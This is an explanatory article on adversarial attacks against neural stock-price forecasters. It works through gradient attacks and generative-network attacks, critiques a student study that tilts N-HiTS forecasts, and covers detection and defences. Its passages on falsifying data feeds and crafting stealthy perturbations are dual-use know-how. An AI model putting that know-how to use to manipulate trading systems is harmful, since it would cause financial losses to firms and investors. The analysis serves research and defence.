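# Adversarial attacks on trading models through generated changes to price sequences

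## Price forecasters, adversarial inputs and generative models

A forecaster is a model that uses past prices to predict a future price, a direction (up or down) or a probability distribution over future prices. Banks, funds and private investors use forecasters to decide what to buy and sell, and software often makes the trades. An adversarial attack on a forecaster is a small, deliberate change to its input prices that moves the forecast much further than an accidental error of the same size would. Computer scientists first studied such attacks on image classifiers in the early 2010s. Work on financial series came later, and there is much less of it. An attacker can calculate the change from the model's equations or train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce it.

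### From a price to an order

A trader receives prices through a data feed, the stream that a broker, exchange or vendor sends. Software turns these prices into features, the numbers that the model reads. One common feature is the log return, the natural logarithm of a price divided by the previous price. If a stock's last five daily closing prices were 100, 101, 100.50, 102 and 103, the first log return is ln(101/100) = 0.995%, and the next three are −0.496%, 1.482% and 0.976%. Log returns add up over time, so these four sum to ln(103/100) = 2.956%. Another common feature is the moving average, the mean of the most recent prices, which is 101.30 over these five days.

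Real systems use more of these. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) computed each stock's rolling averages and standard deviations over 5, 10 and 20 days, along with log returns, a five-day rate of change, averages that give recent days more weight, and the day of the week. The forecaster, an N-HiTS neural network, used 100 days of these features to forecast the next 20 days. On stocks outside its training set, its average error was 3.48% of the price.

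A trading rule then turns the forecast into an action. Suppose the rule is to buy whenever the forecast for tomorrow is more than 0.5% above today's price. If today's price is 103, a forecast of 104 is 0.97% higher, so the software sends a buy order to the exchange. A forecast of 103.40 is only 0.39% higher, so the software sends no order. An attacker therefore needs to change the forecast only enough to cross the threshold. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, that these systems often run with little human oversight, so a small deviation in a model's output can set off a series of automated steps.

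Changing one price also changes several features. If someone raises the fourth price, 102, by 0.1%, the log return from the previous day rises by about 0.1 percentage points, the log return to the next day falls by the same amount, and every moving average that includes that day rises slightly. An attacker who changes prices has to include these feature calculations in the attack, or the features will not match the changed prices. Luszczynski therefore wrote all the feature calculations in PyTorch, a programming library that tracks derivatives.

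### Adversarial inputs as an optimisation problem

Write x for the input (a list of past prices or returns), f for the forecaster and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to x. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any entry. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

L is the loss, which measures how far the forecast is from the outcome y. For a price forecast, it is often the squared error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised this formulation. It is useful because anyone using it must state what the attacker may change and by how much.

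To apply the formula to prices, the attacker must substitute a guess or the model's original forecast for the outcome y, which is not yet known. Luszczynski points out that a larger error is also of little use to someone who cannot predict its direction. These problems explain the interest in targeted attacks, which replace y with a result the attacker chooses, such as "up", and minimise the forecast's distance from it.

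Both versions can use the gradient, the list of derivatives that gives the effect of a slight change in each input on the loss. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and uses derivatives to adjust the model's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which does this in one step:

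x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function keeps the direction of each derivative and discards its size. Because the budget applies to each entry separately, the attack is most effective when it changes every entry by the full amount allowed, however weak that entry's influence.

One step is enough only if the gradient stays roughly the same across the whole permitted range. In a deep network it generally does not. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps of size α, recalculates the gradient after each, and brings the result back within the budget whenever a step leaves it:

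xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL at xₖ))

Π is the projection. With a budget per entry, it clips each price to the allowed range. If the true price is 100 and ε is 0.1%, the false price must stay between 99.90 and 100.10, so if a step lands on 100.13, the projection moves it back to 100.10. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker wants to lower the loss.

This procedure may not find the worst perturbation. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses were similar, so they conjectured that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. They also used the procedure for adversarial training, a defence in which the defender computes the attack on each training example and fits the model to the altered version,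 so that training minimises the loss the attacker maximises. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs.

These calculations assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the model's internals and gradients. In a black-box setting the attacker has neither, and usually trains a surrogate model and computes the perturbation on that. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works against the target model. Zeng and colleagues attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn from the same data, and they warn that keeping a trading model's design secret protects it less than firms suppose. Some attackers instead look for a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern meant to work on many inputs, including future ones.

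### A linear forecaster on 100 returns

A simple forecaster shows why tiny changes can matter. It multiplies each of the last 100 daily log returns by a weight and adds up the results. Half the weights are 0.1 and the other half are −0.1. The attacker can change each return by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The most damaging attack raises every return with a positive weight and lowers every return with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.01% to the forecast, so a hundred of them add 1%. Under the trading rule above, raising the forecast from 0% to 1% triggers a purchase.

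If the same changes have random signs, each still contributes 0.01%, up or down, but most of them cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) is √100 × 0.01% = 0.1%. Random errors would push a forecast of zero past the 0.5% threshold less than once in a million tries. The probability that all 100 signs match the signs of the weights by chance is about 1 in 10³⁰.

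Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n, while the expected effect of zero-mean noise is zero. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift from noise is ε·m·√n. The worst-case shift is therefore larger by a factor of √n, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. Longer price histories and more features increase the attacker's advantage over noise.

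The order of the weights also matters because log returns add up. Fifty increases and fifty decreases cancel over the whole window, so the false series ends at the true price. If positive and negative weights alternate, the false price stays within about 0.1% of the true one. If the fifty positive weights come first, it is about 5% too high halfway through, which would be obvious on a chart. A budget on returns therefore differs from a budget on prices, so percentages from two experiments may not be comparable.

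For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the one-step method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network trained with random changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary one. Training on attacked digits reduced the rate to 17.9%.

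They also argued that deep networks, too, behave almost linearly and are therefore vulnerable, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly on networks built from many linear pieces. An original input and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and the networks switched between pieces more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The toy model's arithmetic is exact for linear forecasters. For deep ones, it helps explain why aligned changes have more effect than noise, but it does not guarantee how much more.

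### Generators, critics and diffusion models

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) defines a generative model as one that takes samples from an unknown distribution and learns to represent an estimate of that distribution. Some generative models assign a probability to any given example, while others can only produce new examples. A model of the second kind, trained on many stretches of real returns, produces new stretches that should have the same statistical properties.

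Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design that most of the attacks on price series borrow. It consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a synthetic example G(z). The discriminator D receives real and synthetic examples and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between them: a step that makes D better at telling the two apart, then a step that makes G's output harder to tell from real data. In symbols, where E stands for an average:

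min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

"Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator, G, to counterfeiters and the discriminator, D, to the police. In theory, training ends when the synthetic examples follow the real distribution exactly and D outputs ½ for every example. In practice, D often learns early to reject every synthetic example with near certainty. Small changes to G then barely affect D's output, so G has almost no gradient to learn from.

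Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, traced the problem to the way the original design measures the distance between two distributions. They gave a small example: real data lie along one vertical line, synthetic data along a parallel line at distance θ. The original measure has the same value, log 2, however near the lines are, and drops to zero only when they coincide. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover distance, is the least cost of shifting one distribution's mass onto the other. In the example it equals |θ|, so every step closer registers as an improvement. The training objective becomes:

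min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

D now outputs a score of any size instead of a probability, and *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that it is called a "critic" because it does not learn to classify. The objective measures the Wasserstein distance only if the critic's score cannot change faster than its input does. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Many later systems instead penalize the critic when the length of its gradient differs from one.

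Diffusion models also generate synthetic data, but without training two networks against each other. Training adds random noise to real examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Masi, Coletta and Bartolini (2026), in *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework*, combined the two designs. They trained a generator and critic on minute-by-minute prices and volumes of several stocks, then used the critic's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards more realistic correlations between those stocks. They aimed to produce better data for simulation and testing.

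"Adversarial" has two meanings in this literature. In a generative adversarial network, it refers to the contest between generator and critic during training, and the output may harm no one. An adversarial input is one designed to attack another model, the victim. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes that the two share an idea but have different objectives. A generator of synthetic prices becomes an attack tool only when someone adds the victim's forecast to its training objective.

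### Whole series and added perturbations

*Generative Models for Security* (2021) distinguishes generators that output a complete adversarial example from those that output only a perturbation to add to a real example.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial examples from scratch. They trained a generator on images of digits, then searched for random inputs z that produced images a person would read as, say, a 3 and a classifier would label as something else. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that small perturbations could fool it on at most 5.8% of images, but 88.8% of the generated images fooled it. The guarantee was still sound, because it covered only inputs close to an existing image, and the generated images were not close to any.

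*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator that takes a real input x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to x. The generator's training loss has one term that rewards a victim output near the attacker's target, one that rewards inputs the discriminator rates as realistic, and one that penalises perturbations above a set size. Training requires the victim's gradients or a surrogate model, but the trained generator needs neither. It produced 1,000 attacked images in under a hundredth of a second, whereas solving a separate optimisation for each image took over three hours. This speed difference could determine whether an attack is feasible against a trading model that receives a new price every second.

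A fully synthetic price history for a listed company contradicts every other record of that company's shares, while a perturbed history stays close to the real one. Fully synthetic series therefore seem better suited to settings with no independent record, such as simulated markets used for training. Luszczynski's generator falls between the two approaches. It outputs a complete series of 99 daily log returns, but it also takes the real series as input and is trained to keep its output close to it.

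### Two routes to the victim

A perturbation computed on a researcher's machine does nothing until it reaches the victim's model, and there are two routes by which it can.

The attacker can falsify the data feed by altering numbers at the vendor, in transit, or on the victim's own computer. Luszczynski wrote sample malware that inserts the attack into the software library that runs the model, and argued that an intruder with that much access can also obtain the gradients. Only the victim sees the false prices. The market itself does not change, so the victim makes a false forecast and then trades at true prices. The attacker can alter any entry in the window, including prices from months ago, by any fraction of a cent. The obvious weakness is that the victim can detect the changes by comparing the feed with a second, honest one.

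The attacker can also place real orders. Many forecasters read the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders by price and size, and anyone with a trading account can add to it. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system, and a second feed would show the same data because the orders are genuine. But the permitted changes are far narrower. In the order-book attack that Zeng and colleagues describe, the attacker can add volume but not remove anyone else's, and the attack's projection step must round order sizes to whole numbers and stay within a fixed amount of capital. The attacker also can't change the previous day's orders. Real orders carry a risk that false data do not, because another trader may accept them and leave the attacker owning or owing shares.

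A false data feed causes losses through the gap between what the victim believed and what the market did. Real orders can change the market price for everyone, including the attacker, as well as the victim's forecast, so a simulation that replays historical prices unchanged will misstate the result of such an attack.

### What counts as a realistic price series

Image researchers can easily test realism by asking people. Song and colleagues showed each generated digit to five paid workers and treated the majority vote as the correct label. On ordinary digits, such votes were right 99.6% of the time. The vote establishes both whether the image looks genuine and whether the classifier has mislabeled it.

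Neither carries over to prices. Few people can tell a real chart from a good imitation, and almost any sequence of positive numbers could be a price history. A chart also doesn't contain the correct forecast the way a picture of a 3 contains its correct label. With a perturbed real series, one can at least compare the forecast with what the stock did next, but a wholly synthetic series has no later prices that could make the forecast wrong. However, according to Luszczynski, small changes are harder to hide in a chart than in a photograph, because a jagged line is more noticeable than a few altered pixels.

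Researchers check generated price sequences against known statistical properties of returns. Cont (2001), in *Empirical properties of asset returns*, collected a set of "stylised facts", regularities that returns show across many markets and instruments, and three of these are the usual checks. Returns have heavy tails, so extreme days occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. They show almost no autocorrelation (linear correlation with earlier returns), except over intervals of about 20 minutes or less. Their volatility also clusters, with turbulent days following turbulent days. *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* expresses this clustering as corr(|rₜ|, |rₜ₊Δ|) > 0, where r is the return, the bars denote absolute value, and the gap Δ ranges from a few minutes to several weeks.

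In *Revisiting Cont's stylized facts for modern stock markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2025) tested Cont's eleven facts on intraday returns for the Dow Jones companies from October 2018 to March 2019 and found support for only eight. Some researchers also use a machine-learning model to test synthetic series. Masi and colleagues train a separate network to tell real series from synthetic ones; the more often it errs, the better the imitation. A defender's detector, a classifier that separates altered inputs from genuine ones, works on the same principle.

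All of these checks suit long synthetic series better than short perturbed ones. Masi and colleagues measured the stylised facts on 9,360 generated minutes, or 24 trading days. If a forecaster reads only 100 daily returns, an autocorrelation estimated from them is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, and a standard deviation by about 7%. If the daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the worst-case perturbation in the toy example raises it to roughly 1.005%, provided that the perturbation's signs are unrelated to the returns. That increase is far too small to detect, although the perturbation moves the forecast by one percentage point.

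## A generative network trained to steepen a stock forecast

In an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, Luszczynski attacked one stock forecaster in two ways, first with gradient steps and then with a trained generator. The project's published figures are detailed enough to test several of its conclusions.

### The forecaster

The data were daily adjusted prices from May 2015 to May 2025 for companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. Luszczynski trained the forecaster on 360 stocks, used 48 to choose its settings and kept 72 for testing. Earlier attacks on forecasters had mostly targeted small networks, and Luszczynski expected a newer design trained on hundreds of stocks to be harder to fool.

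*N-HiTS* (Challu, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) introduced that design for long forecasts. It is a chain of blocks, each of which first shortens its input by keeping only the largest value in each short stretch of days. A small neural network turns the shortened series into a few numbers, and the block interpolates between them to fill in the missing days. For example, a block that computes one number for every four days needs only five numbers for a 20-day forecast. The block also reconstructs the part of the past it has accounted for, and the next block works on what remains. Early blocks shorten the input most and capture slow movements, while later ones capture faster movements. The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' outputs.

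Forecasts built this way tend to be smooth. On the test stocks, the forecaster followed the general trend but missed small daily fluctuations. Luszczynski attributes this to training on so many different stocks, though the interpolation probably also contributes. Such a forecast therefore mostly gives a trader a level and a slope.

### The slope as a target

A simple targeted attack aims for a forecast equal to the true prices shifted by a fixed margin. If it works, the whole forecast moves up or down but keeps its trend, so a trader who looks at the predicted gain from the first day to the last sees no difference. Luszczynski considers it unrealistic for an attacker to draw a complete false forecast for each input, and instead includes the forecast's slope in the loss.

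There are two versions of the slope m. For a forecast y₁, …, yₙ over n days, the endpoint slope uses only the first and last values:

m = (yₙ − y₁) / (n − 1)

The least-squares slope is the slope of the line of best fit through all the values:

m = Σ(i − ī)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(i − ī)²

Here i is the number of the day, and ī and ȳ are averages. Luszczynski's printed formula omits the sum in the denominator.

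Over a 20-day forecast, raising the last value by $1 increases the endpoint slope by 5.3 cents a day and the least-squares slope by 1.4 cents. Raising the fifteenth value by $1 adds 0.7 cents to the least-squares slope and nothing to the endpoint slope. An endpoint attack can therefore leave the middle of the forecast unchanged, which Luszczynski regards as stealthier. But a late uptick may not persuade anyone to buy a falling stock, whereas a least-squares attack has to tilt the whole line.

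Both attacks minimise the same loss:

loss = c · exp(−t · d · m)

The target direction t is 1 for up and −1 for down, and c and d are positive constants. For an upward attack, the loss shrinks as the slope rises and grows quickly when the slope is negative. A third version, which targets a flat forecast, uses the loss c · m².

The constants c and d do not affect the gradient attack, which uses only the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to each input price p. That derivative is −t · c · d · exp(−t · d · m) · ∂m/∂p. Since c, d and the exponential are all positive, every step is the same as it would be if the loss were −t · m. The constants matter only for the generator, whose loss weighs the slope term against a second term.

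Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, easily made complete false forecasts by applying a formula to the model's original forecast. For example, adding an amount that grows steadily with each day ahead tilts the line. Luszczynski's practical objection to false forecasts is therefore weak. The two methods still differ, because a false forecast also sets the level and shape that the attacker wants, whereas the slope loss leaves them free and uses the entire budget on the tilt.

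The same experiments support the choice of trend as a target. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked six large forecasting models pre-trained on many kinds of data. Attempts to change a forecast's overall shape or trend succeeded more consistently than attempts to change a few of its days. Their data came from fields such as electricity, traffic, weather and sales, and included no stock prices.

### Gradient attacks with a 2% budget

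Luszczynski ran the gradient attacks on the first 300 days of each test stock. The forecaster uses 100 days of history to predict the next 20, so its forecasts covered the last 200 days. It made a new forecast for each position of the 100-day window, and Luszczynski averaged the forecasts that fell on the same date. The slopes below are in dollars per day across the 200 averages. The attack budget was 2% of each stock's median price.

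| Attack | Mean absolute error | Endpoint slope | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| Maximise error | $3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| Fixed margin, up | $2.49 | 0.0372 | 0.0200 |
| Fixed margin, down | $2.74 | 0.0332 | 0.0251 |
| Endpoint slope, up | $2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| Endpoint slope, down | $2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Least-squares slope, up | $2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
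| Least-squares slope, down | $2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

The attack that maximises error, projected gradient descent started from the true prices, raised the error by 57% but barely changed either slope. The fixed-margin attacks moved the least-squares slope slightly in the wrong direction. The upward endpoint attack doubled the endpoint slope while adding only 5% to the error, and the upward least-squares attack more than doubled the least-squares slope while adding 16%.

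The error rises so little because tilting the forecast moves many values that had been too low or too high closer to the true price. The least-squares attack added $0.0274 a day to the slope of the fitted line, which moves the line by about $2.74 at each end and $1.37 on average, but the mean error grew by only $0.34. A firm that monitors only its forecaster's average error could easily miss such an attack.

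Electricity forecasts show the same pattern. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes a "mirror" attack that flips the day's predicted prices around their mean, so that expensive hours look cheap. It caused a much smaller average error than an untargeted attack that shifted the whole profile to lower prices. The mirrored forecast is probably worse for anyone choosing when to use electricity, because a uniform shift doesn't change which hours look cheapest.

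The endpoint attack raised the average forecast slope by 0.0339 when aimed upward and lowered it by 0.0339 when aimed downward. Because the original average was 0.0337, the upward attack roughly doubled the slope and the downward attack reduced it to about zero. The proportional change depends on the starting slope, so the same upward shift would have moved a stock with a forecast slope of 0.2 to only about 0.23.

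This also casts doubt on Luszczynski's explanation for why the flat version left the average endpoint slope at 0.0180, further from zero than the downward version did. Luszczynski suggests that the squared penalty is too weak compared with the exponential one, but a penalty's strength cannot matter when the attack uses only signs. The averaging is a more likely cause. The downward attack lowers every stock's slope, and the average happens to be near zero. The flat attack lowers rising forecasts and raises falling ones, so the average slope is a poor measure of how flat the individual forecasts became. The average absolute slope would measure that.

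Even a budget of 0.5% raised the endpoint slope by 30% and the least-squares slope by 34%. The slopes rose nearly in proportion to the budget when it was small, but less than proportionally as it grew. At 4%, the least-squares slope had gained 0.050 and the endpoint slope 0.056, compared with the 0.060 and 0.080 that strict proportionality would give.

Only part of the effect appears to be a weakness specific to N-HiTS. An attacker could also steepen the forecasts of a model that simply repeated the latest price, by lowering the early prices and raising the late ones. Dividing the mean dollar error by the mean percentage error, 3.82%, suggests a typical price of about $56 and a budget of about $1.13. With that budget, the attacker could raise the simple model's least-squares slope by roughly 0.017 and its endpoint slope by roughly 0.011. The actual gains against N-HiTS were 0.027 and 0.034.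 By this estimate, N-HiTS magnified the endpoint attack about threefold, but more than half of the least-squares gain would have occurred with any forecaster that follows prices.

The 200-day slopes also differ from what a trader would see. On any given day, the trader has one 20-day forecast, and Luszczynski does not report how far a typical one tilted. Most of the 200 dates have 20 forecasts to average, but the first and last have only one each, so the endpoint slope depends on two values that are not averaged.

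### A generator trained on two scores

For the second attack, Luszczynski trained a conditional Wasserstein network, a generator and critic that both receive a real example along with their usual input. The real example is 99 daily log returns of the stock with ticker symbol A. The generator combines these returns with 99 random numbers and outputs 99 new returns. Luszczynski also tried generating prices directly, but the results were worse.

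Each generated series then receives two scores. The critic rates its realism by comparing it with the real series. For the second score, the software adds up the generated returns from the true starting price to obtain 100 prices, runs N-HiTS on them, and computes the least-squares loss on the 20-day forecast. Training backpropagates the gradients of both scores through these calculations to the generator's weights. Luszczynski did not use the endpoint slope here because the gradient would have come from only two days of the forecast.

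The printed loss for the generator is:

L = E[D(x̃)] + α · loss(f(x̃))

Here x̃ is a generated series, D the critic, f the forecaster and α the weight of the slope term. The sign of the first term is wrong. The generator minimises this loss, so as printed it would learn to produce series that the critic rates as unrealistic. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* gives the standard version, in which E[D(x̃)] appears with a plus sign in the critic's loss and a minus sign in the generator's. The correct generator loss is:

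L = −E[D(x̃)] + α · loss(f(x̃))

The mistake is probably only in the text, since the generated returns resemble real ones in most respects.

The exponential in this loss is there to make the slope term's gradient shrink as the slope rises. With d = 2, Luszczynski's setting, the gradient at a slope of 0.217 is 65% of its value at zero. Further steepening therefore reduces the loss by less and less, and realism counts for relatively more. Luszczynski found that giving the slope term too much weight produced unrealistic series.

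Luszczynski relied on the critic alone to keep the generated series near the real one. The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, unlike the one Xiao and colleagues used.

To test the generator, Luszczynski drew 2,000 windows of 99 days from the same stock and generated one series for each. The least-squares slope of the 20-day forecast averaged −$0.0024 a day on the real windows and $0.217 a day on the generated ones, which is a rise of about $4 over the forecast. Ten years contain only about 25 non-overlapping windows of this length, so the 2,000 samples provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent ones would.

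For this test, Luszczynski reports endpoint slopes of 0.999 for the real data and 1.050 for the generated data, and concludes that the slope hardly changed. If these were dollars per day, 0.999 would mean that the forecast rose $19 over 20 days, even though its line of best fit is flat. The figures make more sense as the last forecast price divided by the first, which would mean a fall of 0.1% for the real data and a rise of 5% for the generated data. A 5% rise also matches the $4 gain if the price was about $82. If this reading is right, the endpoints moved about as much as the rest of the forecast.

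### Similar returns, different prices

The generated returns had a standard deviation of 1.48%, against 1.63% for the real ones, and a similar interquartile range and skew. Their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, was 4.31, against 5.74 for the real returns. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so the generated returns exceeded the normal value by only about half as much as the real ones did. Luszczynski nevertheless calls the two sets extremely similar, except for the mean.

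The mean daily log return fell from 0.000571 to −0.000985. The difference is 0.16 percentage points a day, about a tenth of one day's standard deviation, and on a histogram of daily returns it would be almost invisible. But log returns add up. Over 99 days, the real mean gives a total of 0.0565 and the generated mean a total of −0.0975. From a starting price of $100:

real: 100 × exp(0.0565) = $105.82

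generated: 100 × exp(−0.0975) = $90.71

The typical generated series therefore ends about 14% below the real one, while the gradient attacks could move each price by at most 2% of the stock's median price. The generator had a much larger effect on the forecast, but it also changed the input much more, so the two results do not show that a generator is the stronger attack.

The critic could do little to prevent this drift, because the limit on how fast its score can change is based on the straight-line distance between two series of returns. Subtracting 0.00156 from each of 99 returns lowers the final price by 14% but moves the series by only √99 × 0.00156 = 0.0155, the same distance as changing one day's return by 1.55 percentage points. The critic therefore cannot penalise the 14% fall more heavily than it could penalise one ordinary day's movement. Luszczynski likewise concludes that the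 generator learned to shift the mean because small shifts in returns have drastic effects on prices.

The drift could also spoil the attack, which is meant to make trading software buy. Suppose that N-HiTS reads the generated series and forecasts a 5% rise from $90.71, to about $95. The software would buy if it took today's price from the same false feed, but if it took the price from the exchange, it would compare $95 with $105.82 and might sell.

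Luszczynski's main evidence of realism is a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.00012. This statistic compares the average similarity within each set of samples with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real samples, y and y′ are generated ones, and k is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), the most common choice for k is a Gaussian curve whose width equals the median distance between samples. Luszczynski set the width the same way.

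Adding a drift to the returns hardly changes this statistic. If 99-day windows contain independent, normally distributed returns with the same standard deviation as the real returns, shifting every return by 0.00156 gives an MMD² of about 0.003, on a scale that runs up to 2. Luszczynski's figure is even lower. Luszczynski does not report the discrepancy between two separate batches of real windows, which would make the figure easier to interpret.

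*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows how a test can miss such a difference when samples have many dimensions. In one experiment, two normal distributions had means one standard deviation apart along one dimension and were identical in the others. The test detected the difference less often as the number of dimensions grew, whatever the width of k. The generator's drift has a total length of about 0.95 standard deviations spread over 99 dimensions, so a similar loss of power is likely.

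Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Visual Realism* that synthetic prices should be tested by how a trading strategy performs on them. They ran a 60-day trend-following strategy on the Shanghai Composite Index and on generated versions of it. The strategy earned 33% a year on the real series and more than 2,000% on series from two common generator designs. That failure is too extreme to illustrate the problem here, because the generated results had an annual volatility of over 990%, or about 60% a day, which the simplest check would reject. The paper's remedy is to add training penalties for mismatches in extreme returns and in three patterns of volatility. None of the four penalties measures the average return, so they would not have stopped Luszczynski's generator from drifting, whereas directly limiting the gap between the generated and real prices would have.

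### Detection and mode collapse

Luszczynski also trained a separate small convolutional network to detect each attack, using examples of that attack. The detectors for the gradient attacks did little better than guessing.

| Attack | Accuracy | Reported "specificity" | Rate for the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint slope | 52.08% | 27.78% | 76.4% |
| Least-squares slope | 56.25% | 26.40% | 86.1% |
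| Generator | 92.83% | 92.66% | 93.0% |

Specificity is the share of negative cases that a classifier labels correctly, but Luszczynski does not say whether genuine or altered series are the negatives. The last column follows from the other figures. Luszczynski also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures accuracy beyond chance, and its values imply that chance accuracy was 50% and the two classes were the same size. Overall accuracy is therefore the simple average of the shares labelled correctly in each class.

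If genuine series are the negatives, as is usual, the endpoint detector caught 76% of attacks but also raised false alarms on 72% of genuine series. If altered series are the negatives, it caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 24% of genuine series. Either way, it could barely tell altered series from genuine ones. The abstract of *Targeted Manipulation* presents the 28% specificity as a success for the attack, which is misleading without the 76% sensitivity.

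The percentages match a test on 144 series, one genuine and one altered for each of the 72 test stocks, in which the endpoint detector classified 75 correctly and the least-squares detector 81. With so few series, neither result is clearly different from chance, and the four-point gap between them means little. The results also do not establish that the attacks are hard to detect. A detector trained on more series might do better, and comparing the prices with a second data feed would expose a 2% change immediately.

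The generator's output was easy to detect because it was repetitive. Almost every series had a large early rise and then a steep fall, after which N-HiTS forecast a rebound. This is called mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output instead of reproducing the variety in its training data. The slope term may have contributed, because it does not reward variety once one shape reliably produces a steep forecast. The critic should penalise the lack of variety, but the slope term works against that penalty.

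Mode collapse also occurs without any attack. *Generative Adversarial Networks in finance* (2021) reports some form of it in every generator tested on financial series, including a Wasserstein network with a gradient penalty like Luszczynski's. The evidence is a visual inspection of the shapes of the generated returns and prices, without a numerical measure of variety.

The detector's 93% accuracy and the discrepancy of 0.00012 seem to conflict because they assess the same generator in different ways. The detector learned during training which patterns separate the classes, while the discrepancy applies a fixed similarity score. The detector is the better guide to realism here, because no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new examples if the two sets of series were indistinguishable.

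A 93% detector could still be impractical. If one window in 1,000 is altered, only about one alarm in 80 would be genuine, because false alarms on the other 999 would far outnumber real detections. The detector was also trained on this generator's output, so it might miss changes from a generator whose output is more varied or tends toward a different shape.

The repeated shape also raises the question of whether N-HiTS made a mistake. The generated history contains a steep fall that never happened, and forecasting a rebound from it may be reasonable. The victim would lose money because the prices were false, even if the forecast was reasonable given those prices.

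### Access, live prices and defences

Both attacks were white-box. Luszczynski did not test either attack on a second forecaster or test the generator on other stocks. Luszczynski warns that tampering with the software around a model can bypass defences built into the model, so firms need to protect the whole system.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested black-box attacks, which don't need access to a model's gradients. One makes a small change to the input, checks the new forecast and keeps the change if the error grows. On sales data, this raised the error of Google's TimesFM forecaster by four times its original value, compared with 45 times for a gradient attack. The black-box attack was stronger against another forecaster, TimeMoE, probably because the model's switching between sub-networks disrupts gradients. Both attacks aimed only to increase error, and their limits on the size of changes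 were scaled to each series' variance, so those limits are not comparable with 2% of a price.

Live trading adds a constraint that the 300-day experiment avoids. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that one day's price appears in many overlapping input windows, and nobody can change it once the victim has recorded it. Attacks that treat each window separately usually assign different false values to the same day. Luszczynski's gradient attack does not have this problem, because it gives each day a single false price. But it chooses all 300 prices together, altering earlier prices based on later ones that a live attacker would not yet know.

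Su and colleagues found that perturbations with one fixed value per date could still seriously reduce the accuracy of four leading forecasting models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the inputs closest to the forecast period, which an attacker working in real time can still change, were usually the most vulnerable. Requiring one value per date also suggests a simple defence. A firm can save each day's input window and compare it with the next day's, because the overlapping prices should match apart from known adjustments for events such as share splits.

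Luszczynski did not simulate any trades, so the experiment does not measure the victim's loss or the attacker's profit. Luszczynski also left out adversarial training, calling it infeasible for this forecaster because each altered 100-day window would need its own file, paired with the true prices for the next 20 days. This is a limitation of the data format, since a training program could compute the altered windows as it needs them, as adversarial training normally does for images.

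## Generators that perturb a series in one pass

Luszczynski's generator produced prices that ended about 14% below the true ones, because its training loss did not limit the gap between the two. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) builds a limit into the generator itself. This generator outputs a perturbation to add to the real series, and after training the attacker can run the generator without the victim's gradients.

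### A perturbation with a built-in limit

The generator G reads a series x and outputs one number for each entry. The perturbation is then:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

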